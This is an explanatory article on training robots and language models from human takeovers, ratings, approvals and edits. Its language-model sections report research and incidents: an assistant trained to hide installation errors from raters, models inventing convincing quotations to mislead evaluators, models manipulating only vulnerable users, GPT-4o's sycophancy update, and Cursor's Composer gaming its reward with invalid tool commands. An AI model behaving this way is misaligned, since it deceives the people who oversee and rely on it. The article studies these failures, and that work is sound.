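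If β is the same for every case, the stable scores are proportional to s and keep the same order. Hardt proves that repeated retraining can recover this pattern even when positive feedback is very strong, if training penalizes high scores enough. Developers can estimate β from two retrainings if nothing else changes in the meantime. In group A, the score rises by 5 points and then by 2.5, so β is 2.5/5 = 0.5, and s is 15% − 0.5 × 10% = 10%.

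That 10% is the rate at which staff would have transferred these patients without the model. If staff were already overlooking many of the ill patients in one group, s has the same error, and removing the model's influence restores the labels that caused the problem.

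## Robots and vehicles trained on human takeovers

Developers of robots and self-driving cars often build a feedback loop on purpose. The machine attempts a task while a person watches and takes control if something goes wrong. The developers then retrain the machine on what the person did, and it tries again. Each takeover is a triggered intervention, like a transfer to intensive care, so it depends on how closely the person is watching and how readily they step in, as well as on the machine's mistake.

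Training robots and vehicles on human takeovers grew out of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the inputs are the robot's sensor readings and the label is the action the person took at that moment. The trained program, called a policy, chooses actions when the robot works alone. The weakness of behavioural cloning is that a small mistake can take the robot somewhere the person never went. A car trained on careful drivers has few examples of drifting towards the kerb, so it may respond badly and drift further. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

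With an earlier method, DAgger, errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. It lets a partly trained policy act and asks an expert what they would have done in the situations it reaches. But in *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people give poor answers when they are not fully in control. A driver whose steering only sometimes takes effect feels a lag and may start to overcorrect. Giving the person full control avoids this problem.

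### What a takeover shows, and what silence shows

A takeover shows that the supervisor thought it better to act than to let the robot continue, but not when the mistake began or whether the robot would have recovered by itself. When no one takes over, the supervisor may have approved of what the robot was doing, looked away, or noticed the problem too late to react.

When a supervisor doesn't take over, that is still good evidence, on average, that the robot is acting correctly. If 2% of moments contain a mistake and the supervisor catches 80% of them, mistakes make up only about 0.4% of the moments without a takeover. But the supervisor will miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. A supervisor who can't see the gripper will miss every bad grip, and a method that treats the lack of a takeover as approval will teach the robot that bad grips are acceptable.

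Three methods of learning from takeovers use the same recording differently. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup to a shelf while its software records ten steps a second. At 4.0 seconds the arm turns too far left, towards a glass jar. The supervisor takes over at 5.2 seconds, steers the cup back on course and returns control at 7.0 seconds.

| Method | 0 to 4.0 s: correct movement | 4.0 to 5.2 s: heading for the jar | 5.2 to 7.0 s: person in control |
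|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the correction | Not used | Not used | Copied |
| Mark the last half-second before a takeover as bad | Good enough | Good enough until 4.7 s, then bad | Example of how to recover |
| Penalise the takeover | No penalty | −1 on the last step only | No penalty |

### Copying the correction

In Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger method, a person takes over when they judge that the robot has left the safe range of situations. Only the person's actions during the recovery become new labels. The cup recording therefore adds 18 labels, all from after 5.2 seconds. The policy can learn from them how to steer away from a nearby jar, but none of them marks the turn at 4.0 seconds as a mistake. The robot may keep turning left and only get better at recovering.

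This method relies on the supervisor noticing danger quickly and correcting it well. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't identify and react to unsafe situations in time. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, although avoiding the situation would be better. A correction can also depend on something the robot's sensors missed, and then the policy can't learn when to make it.

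Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a driving task that involved weaving between stationary cars. They began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues tested only five arrangements of obstacles and caution that the data were too limited for firm statistical conclusions.

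They also used takeovers to estimate when the policy was unreliable. The policy was a group of neural networks, and its "doubt" measured how much they disagreed. The researchers recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the collision rate was about 12 times higher when the car started with doubt above the threshold than below it. The threshold seems useful, but it depends on the supervisor's timing. A slower supervisor would probably have taken over in worse situations, where doubt was higher, so the threshold would have been higher and more situations would have been classed as safe.

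### Good enough until the takeover

HG-DAgger does not train on anything the robot did without interruption. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed using those moments too, because a human's decision not to intervene is also informative. The method learns a value function, which scores the robot's actions in each situation. It treats moments shortly before a takeover as bad and other uninterrupted moments as good enough. In a driving task with a human expert, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute of expert control.

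The approach assumes that people step in soon after the robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable. In the cup example, a half-second window leaves 0.7 seconds of the mistake marked as good enough. A two-second window covers the whole mistake but also marks 0.8 seconds of correct movement as bad. No fixed window suits every delay between mistake and takeover, and labels dated by the start of antibiotics have the same problem.

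A robot trained to be "good enough" also learns only to stay within the range of actions the supervisor tolerates, because it isn't trained to find the best action in that range.

### A penalty for being interrupted

Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. The step just before a human takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The human's correction doesn't have to be good, which helps because people can often spot a mistake they couldn't fix well.

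Reinforcement learning can trace the penalty back to the turn. Suppose rewards count 1% less for each step of delay. The turn at 4.0 seconds comes 11 steps before the penalised step, so its score from this recording is −0.99¹¹, or −0.90. A correct movement at 3.0 seconds scores −0.99²¹, or −0.81, which is hardly better, and the difference becomes clear only over many attempts. If the arm turns left in one attempt in five and the supervisor always steps in 1.2 seconds later, the situation just before the turn has an average score of −0.18. Turning left scores −0.90 and going straight scores 0, so the algorithm can identify the turn as the mistake without anyone choosing a window.

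This works only if takeovers are more likely after worse actions. If a supervisor missed nine out of ten left turns, turning left would score −0.09, which is still worse than the correct action's 0. But if the supervisor also interrupted one in ten correct attempts after the same delay, the two actions would score the same.

Luo and colleagues tested the assumption with simulated supervisors. One kind stepped in with high probability, such as 95%, when a reference value function rated the supervisor's action better than the robot's by more than a margin δ. Otherwise it stepped in only occasionally. Another kind stepped in at random. The table shows results for the supervisors who were worst at the task themselves, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

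| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robotic hand, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A supervisor who was bad at the task could therefore train a good policy by stepping in at the right times. The result of 75 for random takeovers suggests that some of the hopping performance came from something else, perhaps the small dataset used to start the training. When Luo and colleagues made the reference value function less accurate, the policies got worse.

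A robot arm supervised by a real person learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. The timing of human takeovers was therefore informative enough for the robot to learn two short tasks in which failures were easy to see.

A robot can avoid takeovers without doing its job. For example, an arm that holds a cup still indefinitely earns no penalty unless the supervisor gets tired of waiting and takes over. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes interventions as often noisy and incomplete, and says that in many realistic settings avoiding them is necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

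### Cautious and relaxed supervisors

Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts to carry the cup past the jar. A cautious supervisor takes over whenever the cup is about to pass within 5 centimetres, and a relaxed one waits until it is about to hit:

| Path of the cup | Attempts | Cautious supervisor takes over | Relaxed supervisor takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 10 cm from the jar | 40 | 0 | 0 |
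| Passes 3 cm from the jar | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| On course to hit the jar | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If takeovers are penalised, the cautious supervisor trains the robot to keep 10 centimetres away from the jar, while the relaxed supervisor lets it use either safe-looking path. Good-enough labels produce the same difference. If the robot copies corrections instead, the cautious supervisor gives it 60, mostly gentle and early, and the relaxed supervisor gives it 20 sharp swerves close to the jar.

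If the 3-centimetre path is safe, the cautious supervisor has taught the robot an unnecessary detour, but if it sometimes breaks the jar, the relaxed supervisor has approved a dangerous habit. Counting broken jars could show which is true, but the takeover records can't, even if the two supervisors' records are pooled. With equal numbers of attempts under each supervisor, the path would be penalised half the time, and a shift rota that changed that balance would also change the policy the robot learns.

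In Luo and colleagues' theory, the margin δ represents this difference. A cautious supervisor has a small δ and steps in over slight errors. They prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

(shortfall of the supervisor's policy or the reference policy, whichever is smaller) + δε/(1 − γ).

Here ε measures how often the learned policy differs from those two policies, and γ is the discount for delay. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the second term is 10δ, so small tolerated errors can add up over a long task. The bound describes the worst case and assumes that the supervisor steps in according to the rule used in the simulations.

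### Modelling the decision to step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, tried to learn more from each takeover by modelling why it happened. They point out that a person is more likely to stop a robot heading for a glass jar than one heading for a plastic jar, because the mistake would cost more. The person also has to predict what the robot will do, since waiting to see the action may be too late. In their model, the probability of a takeover is

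Φ(g − c),

where g is how much better the person's intended action is than what they expect from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. MILE trains the policy together with a second network that represents the person's expectations of the robot.

The model can account for supervisors with different thresholds for taking over only if the threshold c is set correctly. When g is 2, the probability of a takeover is 84% for a supervisor with c at 1 and 16% for one with c at 3. It is also 16% when g is 0 and c is 1. The same takeover rate can therefore come from a reluctant supervisor watching a bad robot or a readier supervisor watching a robot they expect to do as well as they would. The corrective actions provide further evidence about g, but the developer sets c by hand for each task.

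In simulation, MILE matched or beat HG-DAgger, RLIF and two methods that also learn from moments when the supervisor doesn't step in. The simulated supervisors followed MILE's own model of when people step in, which probably helped it. A more informative test used a real person and a robot arm. The task was to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, which the starting policy couldn't do. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the competing imitation methods improved little.

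Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the arm. The participants intervened about 30–40% of the time, and MILE predicted the timing of these interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But MILE uses only the current situation, so it can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover. In the cup example, it would treat a supervisor who waited from 4.0 to 5.2 seconds out of curiosity as someone who saw little wrong. It also assumes that people know accurately what the robot will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge both limits.

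### When the robot copies traces of the demonstrator

Even a consistent supervisor with perfect timing can mislead a robot that copies actions if the robot's inputs contain traces of those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't brake. This is a form of label leakage, like predicting sepsis from a lactate order, but here the model also has to take the action that produces the clue.

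The driver's previous action can have the same effect as the light. In the video game Pong, de Haan and colleagues added a symbol for the previous action to the screen. The model then predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately but played worse. They also cite Wang and colleagues' experiment in a realistic driving game. A model that saw where its car had recently been predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, it covered about half as much distance as the other model and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

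In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a simple version of this failure, which they call the inertia problem. A car recording ten frames a second produces 300 frames during a 30-second wait at a red light, and the driver accelerates only at the end. A model that stays stopped whenever its speed is zero is right on about 299 of those frames, but it never moves again once it stops.

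They trained models on simulated driving by a program that had full information about the road, so human error can't explain the failure. More data did not reliably help. These are the results in a town without traffic, averaged over three test runs:

| Test conditions | Success with 10 hours of data | Success with 100 hours | Ran out of time with 10 hours | Ran out of time with 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
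| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

Codevilla and colleagues found that the inertia problem became more common with more data, which fits the large increase in the last row. The new-town row shows that the effect was not uniform, and results also varied between training runs. Making the model predict the car's speed from the camera image helped, because the model then relied less on the speedometer. With 10 hours of data, this raised success in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%, but the car still sometimes stayed stopped.

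De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general fix. They trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset by letting the policy act or by asking an expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions. This requires inputs already separated into meaningful parts, such as the brake light and the pedestrian. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that targets the previous action specifically and needs no further driving during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead varied the system's starting state to identify inputs to hide, and demonstrated this on two simple control problems.

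Takeovers also help with this, but only to a limited extent. If the car stays stopped at a green light and the supervisor accelerates, the training data gains an example of starting from rest. But in a two-second correction recorded as 20 steps, only the first step follows an action by the model. The other 19 follow the supervisor's actions, so the previous action again predicts the next one.

### Corrections in large robot models

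A policy's accuracy on recordings is therefore weak evidence that it can do the job. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence (*π∗0.6*, 2025) trained a large robot model on the results of its own attempts as well as on corrections, a method they call RECAP. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a two-armed robot.

After each attempt, people record whether it succeeded. A value function learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Each action then gets a positive mark if it turned out sufficiently better than the value function predicted, and a negative mark otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with their marks, and when deployed it is instructed to produce positive ones. In the cup example, the turn at 4.0 seconds could get a negative mark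 because it makes success later or less likely, even though the supervisor didn't react until 5.2 seconds.

Corrections get a positive mark automatically. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but admit that taking over is disruptive and that the quality of even experts' corrections varies. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve finer points such as speed.

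The baseline for RECAP was the same model trained on demonstrations of each task but not on its own attempts or corrections. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the baseline's successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. For assembling boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

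It is unclear how much the corrections contributed, because none of the main comparisons trained the robot on the same task with and without them. The corrections were not always necessary. In one test, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, but two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections raised its success rate to 97%.

Recording whether an attempt succeeded measures the result directly, which a takeover does not. But when a supervisor rescues a failing attempt, the success is partly due to the supervisor. If the cup reaches the shelf after the correction at 5.2 seconds, the value function may learn that turning towards the jar only delays success by a few seconds, when without help the robot would have broken the jar. Treatment hid the danger of asthma in the pneumonia records in the same way. Attempts without a supervisor's help can reveal what the turn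 would have led to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that RECAP's batches allow independent tests on the physical robot between updates.

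## Ratings, approvals and edits as training signals for language models

A robot's supervisor can usually see whether the cup reached the shelf. People who judge the output of a language model often have no such check, because the output may be an argument, a summary or several hundred lines of code. Developers train on their judgements anyway, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

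1. The language model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person, called a rater, picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

If r(a) and r(b) are the scores, or rewards, of two answers, the reward model assumes that

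P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the log loss on the raters' choices, so with enough data the predicted probability matches the share of raters who chose a. If 70% of raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to the right one, the wrong answer earns a reward ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher.

An answer's correctness affects the reward only through what raters notice. Suppose that raters who spot the error always choose the right answer, and that those who miss it choose the wrong one 90% of the time. If 22% spot it, 70% of all raters choose the wrong answer. With more time, perhaps 60% would spot it and only 36% would choose the wrong answer. Its reward would then be 0.58 lower than the right answer's. Which of the two answers gets the higher reward therefore depends on how long the raters had.

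The fourth step can also exaggerate the raters' preference. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. Under this rule, the best model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, a β of 1 makes the wrong answer appear 70% of the time, in line with the raters' votes. A β of 0.2 raises the odds to (7/3)⁵, or 69 to 1, so the wrong answer appears 99% of the time. A model that predicts transfers to intensive care, by contrast, reproduces the staff's habits without exaggerating them.

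### What the rater could not see

A software assistant does some of its work in the background, where the user can't see it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and judges each attempt by its expected value under that belief. Training then finds the policy that looks best to the rater on average, and collecting more comparisons doesn't change this.

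One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics software. It can skip a package, try to install it with error messages switched on, or try with the messages suppressed. The rater sees only a log, and a blank log could mean that the assistant skipped the package or that it hid a failure. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −5 and skipping 0, and that half of installations succeed:

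| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a rater who thinks 10% of blank logs hide a failure | Value to a rater who thinks 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs, showing errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

The trusting rater assumes a 10% chance that a blank log hides a failure and so values it at 0.10 × (−5) = −0.5. An attempt with hidden errors then looks worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−0.5) = 2.75, and RLHF would train the assistant to hide its errors. RLHF would stop doing so if raters suspected a hidden failure behind more than 40% of blank logs.

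Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. On average, raters overestimate the trained policy's results by more than they overestimate the best policy's, and the trained policy looks better to them. The other failure they describe, overjustification, occurs when raters are too suspicious. If an installation is silent when it succeeds, and raters assume that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant can get higher ratings by producing a long log that the user would rather not read. The log corrects the raters' underestimate but makes the assistant's true performance worse.

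Lang and colleagues consider a rater to whom the same events always look the same. They prove that if the policy this rater ranks first isn't actually the best, it must show at least one of the two failures when compared with a truly best policy that the rater would not rank first. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who doesn't know how the assistant tends to behave. A rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. Real raters are somewhere in between, since someone who has discovered a few hidden failures will trust blank logs less.

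A developer who knows what raters believe about what they can't see can include those beliefs in the reward model. In four small tests with simulated raters, this produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so a developer can't learn from comparisons how the user would value each case. Similarly, it is impossible to separate goals from mistakes using behaviour alone.

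### The diamond in the vault

Raters might try asking the model what really happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a model to answer may not solve the problem. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that uses those predictions to find actions with good-looking results. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model's internal calculations may then include the tampering, even though the picture it predicts looks fine.

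In the best-known version of the thought experiment, the model helps guard a diamond in a vault. Developers want it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train it on answers that people gave after watching the video:

| What happened | What the camera shows | True answer | What a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | A diamond | Safe | Safe |
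| A thief took it | An empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | A diamond | Stolen | Safe |

A model could fit the training answers either by translating its own information into words or by predicting what a person who watched the video would say. Both methods give the same answers in the first two rows, so adding more examples like these doesn't determine which one the model learns. If the training data happens to include a case like the third, the person labels it "safe", and training penalises the truthful answer.

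Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why removing every mistake from the training answers would not ensure that a model learns to tell the truth. Telling the truth and telling people what they believe would then earn the same reward, so something other than the labels would determine which one the model learned.

As a partial remedy, developers could stage thefts with a hacked camera and label them correctly. This would rule out a model that predicts what someone watching the video would believe, but not one that predicts what the better-informed people who staged the theft would believe. The second model would still be wrong about any trick that those people had not thought of or could not understand.

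The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where the thought experiment originated, ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a group of proposals that use pairs of worlds with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A model that predicts human beliefs from the video must answer identically in both, so developers could reward answers that differ. However, a model could easily earn that reward without being honest, for example by answering "safe" in both worlds but changing the wording according to some irrelevant detail.

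Another idea is to favour the simpler method, because predicting a person's beliefs requires a model of the person, but this could select the wrong method, as it could when a program infers goals from behaviour. A truthful answer requires translating the model's description of the world into a person's, and *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls learning that translation the core difficulty. If the model represents the vault in terms no person uses, the translation could be more complicated than a model of the person.

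According to the same summary, the centre is looking for methods that work in the worst case. The thought experiment therefore shows that correct labels do not guarantee honest answers, but it gives no estimate of how often training produces dishonest ones. In practice, the truth may be easier for a model to report, particularly when people can check most of its answers. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

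### Do raters approve more wrong answers after training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. For each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question. The 10 student programmers who evaluated the programs had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests.

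The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or very roughly 3,800 words. Reading one takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so the evaluators could only search for relevant parts.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the other on users' comparisons of different models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. In a pilot, evaluators had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

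Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

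The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on questions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers in the reading task were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

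Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, which would be one way around the diamond problem. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. This may be because the RLHF model's internal activity contained no sign that its programs were wrong, as can happen when a small model writes a bad program.

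### A challenge to the reading results

Most of the later evidence against these findings comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. When they inspected the code, they found two problems in the reading task. The software cut the passages so short that a language model used as a judge classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was also never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

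They repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could read the whole passage and reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved. It didn't fall as the reward rose either, so the newer model or its reasoning had also made a difference.

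The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper did not mention the restriction. Their argument is strong for the reading task. A reward model without the passage is an extreme example of a rater with a partial view, so the original results fit Lang and colleagues' theory, but they are weak evidence about RLHF as a competent developer would run it.

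Chandna and colleagues' challenge is also limited. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would approve more of the wrong answers that remain after the repaired training. In the programming task, which they did not rerun, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code that was harder to read.

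They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how often that happens when developers use paid raters. They treat feedback from ordinary users as a different and better-documented danger.

### Thumbs up from users

Chatbot users press a thumbs-up button because an answer pleased them, not to grade the chatbot, and they seldom check the answer first. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several everyday settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

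A small calculation shows why that pattern pays. Suppose an honest answer gets a thumbs up from 70% of users, while a manipulative one gets it from 95% of vulnerable users and 40% of the others:

| Policy | Average approval if 2% are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 41.1% |
| Manipulative with vulnerable users only | 70.5% |

Training favours the last policy if the model can tell the users apart. A developer who watched the average would see it rise by half a percentage point, and a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would expect to find one with a vulnerable user.

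Williams and Carroll warn that two obvious fixes, further safety training and filtering out bad answers with a second language model during training, can look more promising than they are. Their users were simulated, so the experiment shows what behavior training can produce when some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model's responses sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. Besides flattering people, the responses validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

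OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

The weights are not public, but an invented example shows how a useful signal could do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 2.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 1.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has half the weight of the main signal, the candid answer has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.95. If user feedback has one and a half times the weight of the main signal, the same scores put the flattering answer ahead, 2.85 to 2.6.

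OpenAI's account is preliminary, and the company did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results were good, as one would expect from a model trained partly on thumbs ratings. Like a held-out set of transfer records, the trial measured success by much the same signal as the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users'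 response.

### Accepted code suggestions

Programmers can give feedback on a model's suggestions without rating them. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or carries on typing. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these responses. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect data for the next round of training within two hours.

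In a simplified version of the reward rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real rule also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

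The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. If the old rate was 30%, then for every 100 suggestions the old model showed, the new one showed 79. Programmers accepted about 30 in both cases, but rejections fell from 70 to 49, so the new model interrupted programmers less, as intended.

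For that purpose, accepting or rejecting a suggestion is close to what Cursor wants to know, which is whether the programmer welcomed the interruption. It is a weaker label for whether the code is correct, because a programmer may accept a mostly correct suggestion intending to fix the rest, accept a plausible line with a bug in it, or reject a better solution than the one they had in mind. Jain also describes a filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival product, that decided whether to show a suggestion based partly on whether the programmer had accepted the previous one. That input may reflect the programmer's mood or habits more than the code.

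*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described the same approach for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out longer tasks. The approach produces a new version of the model about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. Whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better sign of quality than whether someone accepted it, although edits with unnoticed bugs also stay.

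Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that those failures would not count. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor counted invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

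Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating than a simulated test does, because people who need working code will complain. This holds for a broken command, but less so for behaviour that users like. The GPT-4o update had looked good in this kind of live comparison.

### What a click on "approve" shows

Some software agents also ask permission before running commands on a user's computer. Approvals could be used to label commands as safe, but those labels may be unreliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97%.

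A careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they do read some requests. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

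Suppose that 1 in 100 commands is dangerous, and combine the testers' refusal rate with the 97% approval rate. Out of 10,000 prompts:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 86 | 9,614 | 0.9% |
| Refused | 14 | 286 | 4.7% |

Commands that users approve are only slightly less likely to be dangerous than commands overall, at 0.9% compared with 1%. Refused commands are more likely to be dangerous, but about 19 in 20 refusals have other reasons, such as the user wanting a different approach. A model trained on these approvals and refusals would mostly learn what users find inconvenient. It could also improve its predictions by counting the earlier prompts in the session, just as a sepsis model can use the time of day.

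The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the researchers had planted the commands and knew they were dangerous, so the comparison used better labels than the clicks provide.

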